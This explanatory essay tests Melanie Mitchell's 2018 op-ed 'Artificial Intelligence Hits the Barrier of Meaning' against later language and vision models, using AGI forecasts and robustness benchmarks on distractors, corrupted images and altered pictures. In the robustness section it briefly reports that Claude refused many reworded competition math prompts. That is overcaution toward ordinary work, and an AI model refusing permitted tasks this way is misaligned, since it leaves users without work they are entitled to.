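# Melanie Mitchell's 2018 op-ed "Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning", checked against large language models

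## What the op-ed argued, and the forecasts it rejected

The New York Times published the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's op-ed "Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning" on 5 November 2018. Mitchell argued that the AI systems of the day made strange, unhumanlike mistakes because they did not understand what they processed. She wrote that bigger networks and more data would probably not fix this, and that forecasts of human-level AI by the mid-2020s would prove wrong. The open-access journal *Information* reprinted the piece in February 2019, with slightly different wording and numbered references.

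When Mitchell wrote the op-ed in 2018, she was an AI researcher with posts at Portland State University and the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. As a student she had joined the group of Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and studied how minds make analogies, as she recalled to the mathematician Steven Strogatz in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

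By 2018, AI programs could recognise faces, transcribe speech, spot financial fraud, translate between many languages and beat the best human players at chess and Go. Much of this relied on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. A neural network is a program of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. During training, a separate program measures the error in the output and adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce it. A large language model (LLM) is a very large network trained in this way to predict the next word of a text. According to Mitchell's June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion adjustable connections, and developers follow word prediction with further training on conversation, instructions and hard problems. Reasoning models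 are LLMs that have learned to write out intermediate steps before they answer. ChatGPT was released to the public in November 2022, four years after the op-ed, and none of the systems the op-ed criticised was a chatbot of that kind.

### The argument, step by step

The title comes from the mathematician and philosopher Gian-Carlo Rota, who wrote in 1986, "I wonder whether or when artificial intelligence will ever crash the barrier of meaning." Mitchell still considered this the most important question about AI. Her later workshop report, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (2020), explains the phrase as the belief that people actually understand the situations they meet, while even the most advanced AI systems do not yet do so in a humanlike way. The op-ed builds on that belief.

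1. The best deep-learning systems fail when their input changes in ways that people ignore or barely notice. Mitchell's examples run from a phone that heard "bareheaded" as "bear headed" to vision programs that misjudged a living room once it contained a small elephant.
2. They fail because they do not understand their inputs or outputs "in any humanlike way". They rely on shallow features.
3. Humanlike understanding rests on common sense about the physical world and about other people's aims, and on the ability to generalise, form abstract concepts and make analogies. Researchers had tried for decades to give machines these things, with little progress.
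4. Bigger networks and more data will "likely" not supply them. The field needs to step back and study intelligence itself, together with other sciences.
5. So the current forecasts of human-level AI will fall short.

Mitchell states her conclusion about the forecasts in the second paragraph, before any of the evidence, with the words "I'm certain". She gives a different reason for it there, which is that she had worked in AI for decades and had watched similar predictions fail. In The Yale Review she cites Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would do any work that a man can do. Her reason is respectable, but past failures don't show when a forecast will succeed, so they support doubt better than certainty. She wrote only "likely" in her claim about bigger networks, where she had an argument about mechanism.

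The claim that these failures come from a lack of understanding is the least supported step in the op-ed's argument. Mitchell's examples show that the systems failed, but not why, and a network might misread a noisy photograph for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Mitchell knew that the matter was open. In October 2018, a month before the op-ed, she and the computer scientists Barbara Grosz and Dawn Song held a workshop for thirty researchers at the Santa Fe Institute. The questions they sent out beforehand included whether a lack of understanding makes deep networks vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered on purpose so that a model errs where a person would not), and whether one could defend a system without giving it humanlike understanding. In her report on the workshop, Mitchell wrote that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of AI, and that researchers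 were still debating whether more data or more layers would overcome them. In the op-ed, she wrote without qualification that the lack of understanding "renders these programs susceptible" to errors and attacks. The difference is partly due to writing for a newspaper rather than a journal, but the report's more careful wording better reflects what anyone knew in 2018.

### How to score it

The op-ed mixes claims of different kinds, and a success by a model of 2026 bears on them differently.

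Mitchell's description of the systems of 2018 could be refuted only by evidence about those systems, not by results from later models. For instance, an experiment she cited might turn out to be faulty.

The description does imply a prediction. If the faults come from a lack of understanding, and bigger networks will probably not supply it, then the faults should last until researchers find something new. Later models test this fairly directly. A fault that disappears from a system whose makers mostly enlarged the network and its training data counts against Mitchell, while one that survives every enlargement, or goes away only once somebody borrows an idea from the study of the mind, counts for her. Training on human judgements of a model's answers, or on long written-out reasoning, involves more than added size, but it is hardly the "new insights into the cognitive mechanisms we ourselves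 use" that Mitchell asked for. If such training fixes a fault, that counts against her forecast that the cure would come from cognitive science, but less against her doubts about size alone.

"Understanding" is the hardest part to score, because the word has at least two readings, and they call for different evidence.

On the behavioural reading, the test is whether the system still fails. Mitchell records a 2018 workshop participant's example that a machine that understands "jump" should jump on command, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling and jump gently when people stand close by. Repeated success or failure on new variations like these is evidence for or against understanding. One high test score is weak evidence, since a system can be right for the wrong reasons. The Yale Review essay describes a 2018 network that classified skin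 lesions very accurately, partly by detecting the rulers that doctors tend to lay beside malignant ones. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Mitchell describes an AI system that answered questions about scientific diagrams and kept answering them after the experimenters removed the diagrams. Success therefore counts only on new questions, with controls that rule out such shortcuts.

On the other reading, the question is whether the system works internally as people do. Good behaviour alone can't settle this, because two quite different processes can give the same answers. Evidence from inside the network would count against Mitchell if it showed, for example, that the system uses causal models of objects and people to reach its answers. Evidence that correct answers come from word associations would support her, as would a pattern of errors that no human learner makes. Researchers who study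 the inner workings of networks are looking for this kind of evidence, but Mitchell told Strogatz that nobody had yet worked out the right way to do it. Her claim could also become too hard to disprove. Some participants at the workshop held that understanding requires a body, and by that standard a text-only LLM fails regardless of how it performs on any test.

A forecast of human-level AI is about what machines can do. If Mitchell meant only that networks work differently from brains, she could be right and human-level AI could still arrive on schedule. Her argument counts against the forecasts only if a machine must understand to perform at a human level.

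### The forecasts of Zuckerberg and Legg

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told the magazine Fast Company that one of "our goals for the next five to 10 years" was to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", which he listed as "vision, hearing, language, general cognition". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) printed the remark on 16 November. Mitchell quoted it in 2018 as a recent declaration, but it was three years old, and Zuckerberg had framed it as a goal. In April 2016 he gave a narrower version. According to BigDATAwire (2016), which put the window at 2021 to 2026, he again expected machines to surpass people at seeing, hearing and language, but added that such computers would not necessarily be thinking or be better in general.

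The original ten years ran out in November 2025. The part of the forecast about the senses held up fairly well on benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare systems. Mitchell quotes a report in Nature that AI systems "very nearly match or exceed human performance" in tasks that include reading comprehension and image classification, but she objects in The Yale Review that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. The forecast about "general cognition", which isn't a sense, is harder to judge. Zuckerberg attached no test to it, and whether machines have reached it depends on what one means by human-level AI.

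According to the op-ed, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted that "human-level AI will be passed in the mid-2020s". Mitchell cites a wiki page about Legg's views and gives no date for the remark. Legg's own forecasts were more cautious. TIME reports that he told the website LessWrong in 2011 that there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, an estimate he says he first made more than two decades ago. In 2011 he also gave a 10% chance by 2018 and a 90% chance by 2050. At the end of that year he described his forecast as a lopsided curve with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. That makes 2025 the most likely single year but puts more than half of the probability after it, and the prediction quoted in the op-ed leaves out this uncertainty.

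Legg has not changed the date since, but he has made the target more precise. It is now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he helped to introduce, and he divides it into grades. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his definitions. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories or symphonies, and Legg expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. He also proposes a test in which a system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system must then spend months looking for a weak point without finding one.

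By September 2026, OpenAI had released its model GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, pointed to Astra and said that AGI had arrived. Legg disagreed. He told the Financial Times that it was too early to announce AGI, and he still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). His colleagues at Google DeepMind also think AGI is close, Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. Demis Hassabis, another of the laboratory's founders, expects it in two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

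With the mid-2020s nearly over, Legg does not think his forecast has come true, even in its minimal form. By Legg's own definition, Mitchell was right that it would fall short, though it is not yet clear by how much. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, the blunt version of Legg's forecast will have missed by two or three years, which would be weak support for the op-ed's wider claim that people "vastly underestimated" the difficulty.

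### What "human-level" has to mean

How well the forecasts held up depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI has defined it as a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. If Brockman is right that the AGI era has begun, then Legg's mid-2020s date was about as good as technology forecasts get, and Mitchell's certainty was misplaced. But Legg says Astra does not seem to him to meet even OpenAI's standard. *A Definition of AGI* requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures them with the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model that breaks human cognition into separate abilities. Because versatility is a separate requirement, a system that excels in some abilities but has large gaps in others could still fall short. The definition in TIME, an AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can do, is stricter still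 because it includes the work of specialists.

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved two conjectures that very few people in history could have proved. One was the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The other was the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how well computers can approximate hard optimisation tasks, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse*.

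Also in October, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested a different sort of research. Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI systems, and compared the results with a recent method by human researchers. The models had not seen the human method. A model that had seen it could reproduce it, so a good score would be weak evidence that it can invent.

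Neither the proofs nor a test of this kind can settle whether minimal AGI is here, because most people can't prove the Unique Games Conjecture or invent a training method. Inventing a training method bears on full AGI, which includes exceptional feats. The proofs remove one easy argument for Mitchell's side, that deep learning can't produce original intellectual work of the first rank. In July, Strogatz had asked Mitchell about a smaller case, an AI solution to the unit distance problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. She was willing to call it creative, but she wondered whether mathematics might turn out like chess, where a computer's victory over the world champion in 1997 did not necessarily lead to advances in other fields. She also noted that many questions in science are not well formulated and can't be settled by anything like a proof.

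Her main argument in 2026 against forecasts of this kind is that a job involves more than doing separate tasks. Developers test AI on such tasks, for example classifying a medical image or writing code to a specification. A job, Mitchell writes in The Yale Review, also requires a person to see how the tasks relate and to adapt when circumstances change. Her example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because it was obvious that deep learning would outdo them within five years. Ten years later, Mitchell notes, AI has not replaced any radiologists and there is a shortage of them, although programs can beat doctors on the benchmarks.

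Strogatz's partial reply was that if the machines really are good at reading scans, people may keep only the open-ended part of the work, and he suspected the same might happen to mathematicians. Mitchell answered "Maybe", adding that she would not be surprised if jobs like his changed quite a bit. A stronger reply is that Hinton's remark contained both a claim about ability and advice about careers, and the number of working radiologists bears mainly on the advice. Hospitals might keep hiring because the law requires a doctor's signature, or because cheaper scans lead to more scans, even if the software reads every image better than a person would. More importantly, tying tasks together and adapting to surprises are also cognitive abilities that can be tested, and Legg's months-long search for weak points is an attempt to test them. Mitchell's argument is therefore strong against anyone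 who infers human-level AI from a list of benchmark scores, but much weaker against a forecast like Legg's, which already requires more than those scores.

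## Reading: added sentences, ambiguous words and misheard speech

In the op-ed, Mitchell wrote that programs which read a document and answer questions about it go wrong when someone appends a snippet of irrelevant text. The evidence came from *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (2017), by the Stanford computer scientists Jia and Liang. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. The best program at the time had an F1 score of 84.7, compared with 91.2 for people. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. Jia and Liang suspected that the programs reached their scores largely by matching words in the question to words in the paragraph.

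To find out, they gave each paragraph a distractor, a sentence that seems to answer the question but doesn't. Creating a distractor takes four steps.

1. Change the key words of the question. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign distribution.
2. Pick a fake answer of the same type as the true one, in this case "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
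4. Have crowdworkers correct the grammar, and have others throw out any sentence that contradicts the true answer.

One paragraph was about the oldest quarterbacks to play in a Super Bowl, and the question was who had been 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A program called BiDAF correctly answered John Elway. Then Jia and Liang added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and BiDAF answered Jeff Dean. The new sentence is about a different game and gives a jersey number instead of an age. Its only similarities to the right answer are a quarterback, a number in the high thirties and a bowl with a Roman numeral.

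The average score of sixteen programs fell from 75.4 to 36.4. That is a worst case, because Jia and Liang tried up to five distractors on each question and kept the one that lowered the score most. The fair comparison uses a single distractor picked at random, which lowered the programs' average by about 29 points, to about 46.6, and people's by about three, from 92.6 to 89.2.

This is probably the op-ed's best support for inferring from these systems' failures that they don't understand. A vision program fooled by a little noise in a photograph is overreacting to a change that doesn't matter. The reading programs instead treated two sentences with different meanings as if they were the same, which is what one would expect from a system that goes by surface features. Mitchell's claim accurately described the reading programs of 2018.

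### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The models of the next few years were far larger, but at first they did little better. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of a related attack, AddSentDiverse, on five OpenAI models. They ranged from an early descendant of GPT-3 to the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo, and each prompt included three worked examples. All five models lost between 19 and 23 points, and the newest lost the most.

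Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested subtler distractors on questions that require a reader to combine two paragraphs. One question asks for the seating capacity of the arena where a hockey team, the Lewiston Maineiacs, played its home games. One real paragraph names the arena and another gives its capacity. GPT-4 wrote fake paragraphs that follow the same two steps but change one detail, so that the team plays its *playoff* games at an invented Maple Leaf Arena, which holds 4,500. GPT-4's own score fell 14 points when four such paragraphs were among the ten it had to read.

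| Tested | Added text | F1 before | F1 after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixteen programs of 2017 | one sentence | 75.4 | 46.6 | Jia and Liang |
| People | one sentence | 92.6 | 89.2 | Jia and Liang |
| text-davinci-003 | AddSentDiverse | 89.6 | 68.0 | Ye and colleagues |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | AddSentDiverse | 80.7 | 58.0 | Ye and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | two fake paragraphs | 87.1 | 79.9 | Bhuiya and colleagues |
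| GPT-4 | four fake paragraphs | 91.1 | 77.0 | Bhuiya and colleagues |

The tests in this table differ too much to show a trend. Nearly all the programs of 2017 had trained on SQuAD itself, while the LLMs had only a few examples in a prompt. Two-step questions are harder, and four fake paragraphs are a bigger obstacle than one added sentence. A chat model also gets a lower F1 score if it gives the right answer in a full sentence, as Ye and colleagues point out. The two GPT-4 rows used different questions, so they start from different scores. The fairest comparison is between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with four fake paragraphs. GPT-3.5 lost 35 points and GPT-4 lost 14, though GPT-4 was tested on only 250 questions and a narrower mix of them.

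It's also less clear that people would pass the 2024 test. Bhuiya and colleagues gave 49 of the altered questions to five people with college-level education, who averaged 70.6%, even though they saw only the relevant lines and chose from four or five options. A score based on agreement within the group was 84.6%. Since the same people did not answer unaltered questions, we can't tell how much the fake paragraphs lowered their scores.

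One finding from this study counts against Mitchell's forecast. An older trap for the same set of questions added paragraphs that shared many words with the question, and it had exposed weaknesses in earlier programs. Three open LLMs (two sizes of Llama 2, and Mixtral) scored the same or slightly better with those paragraphs added. So by 2024 at least some models relied less on crude word matching, and the traps that still worked depended on details that a hurried reader might miss too.

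### The kiwi problem

Mitchell gave a school arithmetic problem as an example in The Yale Review in June 2026. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, though five of Sunday's fruit are slightly undersized, and the solver has to give the total. Size doesn't affect the count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

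The problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple. They turned 100 problems from a popular arithmetic benchmark into templates, then added clauses that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. Every model did worse, and Phi-3-mini had the largest drop in accuracy, over 65%. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, helped some models but not others. Mirzadeh and colleagues think the models copy steps from their training data, where a remark like the one about small kiwis often calls for a subtraction. The most advanced closed model in the study was o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so by the time Mitchell cited the example, it was weak evidence about the best systems available.

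*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) rebuilt the test with a control. For each misleading clause, which resembles an instruction to calculate, the researchers wrote a filler clause that contains the same number but gives no hint of a calculation. The misleading clauses lowered accuracy by roughly ten points, and the filler lowered it by 5 to 7. Filler without any digits made no measurable difference, so the harm came from the stray number and the misleading wording rather than from the extra words alone.

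That pattern fits the Apple team's explanation, but a more charitable one is possible. Numbers in school problems are nearly always there for a reason, and a pupil who has learned this might also subtract the small kiwis. Researchers would have to test pupils to show that the mistake is unhumanlike.

Problems with no sensible answer give a better sign that something is missing. According to *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 gave acceptable answers to about 98% of ordinary word problems. But o3 also "solved" 29% of the nonsensical ones, and the five models in the study declined to answer only about a third of them. Someone who pictures the situation before calculating should notice that it makes no sense.

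### Irrelevant text in 2026

By 2026, plainly irrelevant text hardly changed the average score of the best models. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of made-up words before questions from four hard benchmarks. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with its reasoning switched off, changed by at most 0.9 points on any of them. In 2017, adding ten common words had cut the scores of four reading programs from about 76 to 46, although Jia and Liang had searched for the words that did the most harm.

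Although the average stayed steady, scores on individual questions changed a good deal. Zhang and colleagues put each question to a model twenty times on its own and twenty times with nonsense in front. If the nonsense reduces a model's correct answers on one question from 16 out of 20 to 10, a fall of 30 points, and another question gains 30 points, the average doesn't change. On the tenth of questions with the largest losses, GPT-5.5 lost up to 12.2 points after a correction for chance, and Mistral Large 3 lost up to 53. These questions differed from model to model, and ambiguous questions were no more likely to be among them. For GPT-5.4, a little reasoning removed most of the effect, but more reasoning did not remove the rest. A person has no reason to change an answer about chemistry because a page of gibberish came first. Mitchell described this kind of fault, though it is now much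 smaller in the best models.

Distractors that resemble the question lower scores more. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), Lee, Jo and colleagues built NoisyBench from eleven existing tests, ranging from competition mathematics to customer service. With these distractors, the harmonic mean of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores, which gives extra weight to the lowest ones, fell by 38%, from 77.8 to 48.0. The ordinary mean fell by 29%, from 80 to 57.

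Some of these distractors would probably mislead people too. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them, and an LLM also checked that they left the right answer unchanged. One published failure suggests that the check was too lenient. The question says that two parents, Noor and Miguel, refused to sign a school permission slip, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The official answer is that there isn't enough information. But the model's written reasoning suggests that the added text described Noor listening to her husband and accepting his view. The model chose Noor, as many people would. Random chat histories make a cleaner test, since nobody would treat a stranger's conversation as evidence, and they still cut Gemini's average by 20%.

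Newer models have done better on logic puzzles, which have indisputable answers. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to each puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell only from 99.7% to 98.8%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 85.9% to 76.6%. Padding of similar length had little effect, so the content of the rules caused the drop. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), a November test of models anyone can download, found that most stayed steady with 32 irrelevant rules. The small Qwen3.5-9b made no mistakes even with 128, while the larger deepseek-r1:14b fell to 65% with 64.

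Results are also mixed when the text itself is changed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 13 ways that alter the text but not the problem. The leading models mostly coped, although Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Some open-weight models lost as much as 54% of their accuracy on average. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors in the question lowered even GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points in its reasoning mode. That was a larger drop than in its standard mode, even though reasoning had protected the model against nonsense placed before the question.

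### What reduces the distraction

The evidence on model size tends to support Mitchell. Lee and colleagues compared versions of the model Qwen3 with 0.6 to 32 billion adjustable connections. Larger versions resisted distractors better up to a point, but the results at 14 and 32 billion were nearly identical.

Training helped more. A small Qwen3 model scored 24.6 with look-alike distractors. Rewarding it for right answers raised the score to 31.5, and also rewarding it for picking out the useful information in a noisy text raised it to 33.4. This didn't solve the problem, but the improvement owed nothing to the study of human thought, which is where Mitchell expected a solution to come from. However, Zhang and colleagues found that the usual training to follow instructions made two open models more sensitive to irrelevant text.

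In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked inside five small open models as they completed sentences such as "The capital of Germany is". When the sentence "Computers are useful" came first, the models gave "Berlin" a lower score, although what they had stored about Germany was intact. The researchers traced part of the loss to a few attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to the point where the model picks the next one. These heads drew partly on the added sentence and contributed less towards the right answer. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from drawing on the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average.

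Mitchell's workshop had asked about defending against such faults without humanlike understanding. For this fault in these models, that seems partly possible, because the repair teaches the network nothing about Germany or computers. Such a defence is less likely to work on the Jeff Dean and Maple Leaf Arena examples, where the added text is on topic and a reader has to understand it to see that it doesn't answer the question.

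### The pig in the pen and the bareheaded man

The op-ed also gives two everyday examples of machines missing the meaning of a sentence. A translation program translated "pen" in "I put the pig in the pen" as the French *stylo*, a pen for writing. A phone transcribed "bareheaded" as "bear headed" in "The bareheaded man needed a hat".

French has different words for a writing pen and an animal pen, and the grammar of the sentence allows either. To choose correctly, a translator has to know that a pig doesn't fit inside a writing pen and that farmers keep pigs in enclosures. In the speech example, "bare" and "bear" sound the same, so a listener can't tell them apart from the recording alone. The listener chooses "bare" by knowing that a man with nothing on his head may want a hat.

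The philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel made the same point in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". In his example, a little boy has been looking for his toy box and finds it in his playpen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could work out that "pen" meant a playpen and not a writing pen, so fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. A machine would need something like a universal encyclopaedia, and he dismissed that idea as fantasy.

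His example is harder than Mitchell's. Pigs and pens often appear together in text, as do bare heads and hats, so a program could get both of her sentences right through word association alone. Boxes and playpens have no such association, so a reader has to compare their sizes. "The pen was in the box" uses the same words with the nouns swapped, but now the pen is probably for writing. A speech system would face a similar test with "The bear-headed man took off his mask", where the usual spelling, "bareheaded", would be wrong.

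Success on the original sentences would prove little today. Bar-Hillel's has been a textbook example for decades, so an LLM's training data very likely includes both the sentence and its explanation. This problem is called data contamination: the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. A convincing test would use many new pairs like the box and the pen, in which the words stay the same and only knowledge of the world determines which meaning is right. Bar-Hillel's practical objection has weakened in any case, since the text that LLMs train on includes a fair approximation of his encyclopaedia. The new pairs would test whether a system uses that knowledge.

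## Robustness: altered images, unfamiliar games and deliberate attacks

Mitchell's remaining examples concern robustness, which means keeping the right answer when the input changes in ways that should not matter. Vision programs failed on noisy photographs and on rooms containing an out-of-place object. Game-playing programs failed when the game changed slightly, and attackers could deliberately fool almost any kind of program. She attributed all these failures to one cause, a lack of humanlike understanding. If she was right, they should shrink or persist roughly together.

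### Damaged photographs

Mitchell's evidence on damaged photographs came from Hendrycks and Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018). They took photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing object recognition, and damaged them in 15 ways, including noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. They then scored each network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100 and lower scores are better.

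ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, better than AlexNet, but it also made far fewer errors on undamaged photographs (23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%). A second score counts only the errors that the damage adds. ResNet-50 got 105 on that score, slightly worse than AlexNet, according to the final version of the study, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that these "superhuman" classifiers were "decidedly subhuman".

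That supports Mitchell's description of the networks of 2018, though she exaggerated when she wrote that such changes do not affect human recognition "in the slightest". Hendrycks and Dietterich write that the damage can be "pulverizing" at the highest strengths.

The study she cited also found that larger networks were more robust, which doesn't fit her forecast. Moving from ResNeXt-50 to the much bigger ResNeXt-101 improved the first score from 68.2 to 62.2 and the second from 88.6 to 80.1, so the gain didn't come only from better accuracy on clean pictures.

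Training data seems to have helped as well. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) found that vision-language models, which are LLMs that also accept images, are "fairly robust to many common corruptions". This is presumably because their huge training sets contain many imperfect pictures. Noise, snow and some kinds of blur still caused problems. In *MMDT*, a harsher test by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o lost about 16% of its performance on images with severe blur, noise or pixelation, or redrawn in styles such as Van Gogh's. That figure probably overstates the everyday problem, because the researchers kept only images that had already caused errors in other models. Some of the damage may also have made small objects impossible for people to see.

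Enough blur removes the information needed to recognize what is in a picture. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) shows captions by versions of the open model LLaVA for one picture under increasing blur. They start with "A table with a vase of flowers on it" and end with windows and reflections. It's hard to call that an unhumanlike mistake without captions from people who saw the same blurred picture.

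### The elephant and the five-legged dog

Mitchell's example of the out-of-place object comes from *The Elephant in the Room*, by Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018). They cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it at different positions across another. At each position they ran an object detector, a program that draws boxes around things and names them. In one living room, the detector often missed a pasted elephant and at one position labeled it a chair. It also missed a cup and a book elsewhere in the room and labeled a chair as a couch.

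Across 29 images, the pasted object changed what the detector found elsewhere at 20.6% of the positions where it was placed. Among positions where it covered no other object, the figure was 4.5%. So the long-range effect Mitchell described is real, but much of the change seems to have come from overlap, which also makes objects harder for people to recognise.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggested causes that have little to do with meaning. Detectors of the time classified an object using a rectangle around it, which included some of the background. One detector labelled a half-hidden cat a zebra, but labelled it a cat after the researchers blanked out everything else.

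Vision models still recognise an object less reliably when it appears beside something unexpected. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared photographs of objects that usually appear together, such as a toaster and a microwave, with photographs of unlikely pairs, such as a toaster and a car. Five kinds of vision model scored 5 to 11 points lower on the unlikely pairs. Larger models had a smaller gap, but more training data did not narrow it. This is roughly what Mitchell predicted. Pasting unlikely objects into the training images cut the gap by up to 23 points on artificial scenes but by at most 1.6 points on real photographs.

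A gap of this size doesn't clearly distinguish the models from people. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that people also take longer to recognise things out of context. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) found that a scene helps models identify an object that belongs there and distracts them from one that doesn't. Any observer who uses context would probably show a similar effect.

Pictures that contradict expectation cause much bigger failures. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues showed five leading models altered pictures, such as five-legged dogs, three-legged birds and Adidas logos with a fourth stripe, and asked them to count the legs, stripes or other features. The models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures, but their accuracy on the altered ones averaged 17%, and only 2% for animal legs. About three-quarters of their answers on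 the altered pictures gave the number that would be right for the unaltered version.

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) found smaller drops in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, even though its prompts drew attention to the usual answer before asking the question. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, which covers 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.

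| Who answered | Ordinary pictures (% right) | Altered pictures (% right) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five models of 2025 | 100 | 17.1 | Vo and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 78.3 | 46.7 | Sun and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.7 | 46.6 | Sun and colleagues |
| Sixteen models | 91.6 | 49.5 | Alzahrani and colleagues |
| People | 98.9 | 97.5 | Alzahrani and colleagues |

The higher scores in the later tests don't show that models improved, because the pictures and questions differ. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 did similarly badly on their test. The human scores come from majority votes among 25 people, which hide individual mistakes. People working under time pressure scored anywhere from about 45% to 96% on the test by Vo and colleagues. Even so, counting a dog's legs is trivial for a person, and the models' errors follow a pattern. In *CounterCount*, 77% of the wrong answers were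 the normal number for the animal or object.

The network does encode the extra leg. Vo and colleagues found that a simple program could read the number of legs from the image-processing part of vision-language models with 95% accuracy. The information is lost between that part and the answer. Alzahrani and colleagues likewise found that models which gave the usual number had put less weight on the parts of the image they were supposed to count.

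Mitchell's diagnosis does not fit this error well. She thought machines failed because they lacked everyday knowledge, but here a model has the knowledge that dogs have four legs and wrongly applies it to an image of a dog with five. More facts about dogs would not fix the error, though one can still call it a failure of common sense, since a sensible person knows when to look again.

Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the models that some pictures were altered raised the average by 4.3 points. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off written reasoning for most of their tests, and switching it on for four open models added 3.8 points. Larger models did better in most families, but Claude Sonnet 5 scored 47.5%, below the open model Gemma-4-31B at 64.6%. The study did not include the strongest public models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the fault may be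 smaller in them.

### Unfamiliar games

Mitchell writes that programs that play a game at a "superhuman" level are "completely lost" when the game changes slightly. One source was *Schema Networks* (2017), by Kansky, Silver and colleagues. They trained a deep-learning program on Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and then moved the paddle a little higher on the screen. A human player would adjust within seconds, but the program played badly. It had presumably learned which moves suit which patterns on the screen, and nothing in its training had required it to treat the paddle as separate from its usual position.

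Kansky and colleagues' own system handled the change. It represented the game as a set of objects and learned what causes what. It had an advantage, though, because it received the objects as input and did not have to find them in the image. In 2018 this result was good evidence for Mitchell's proposed solution as well as her account of the problem.

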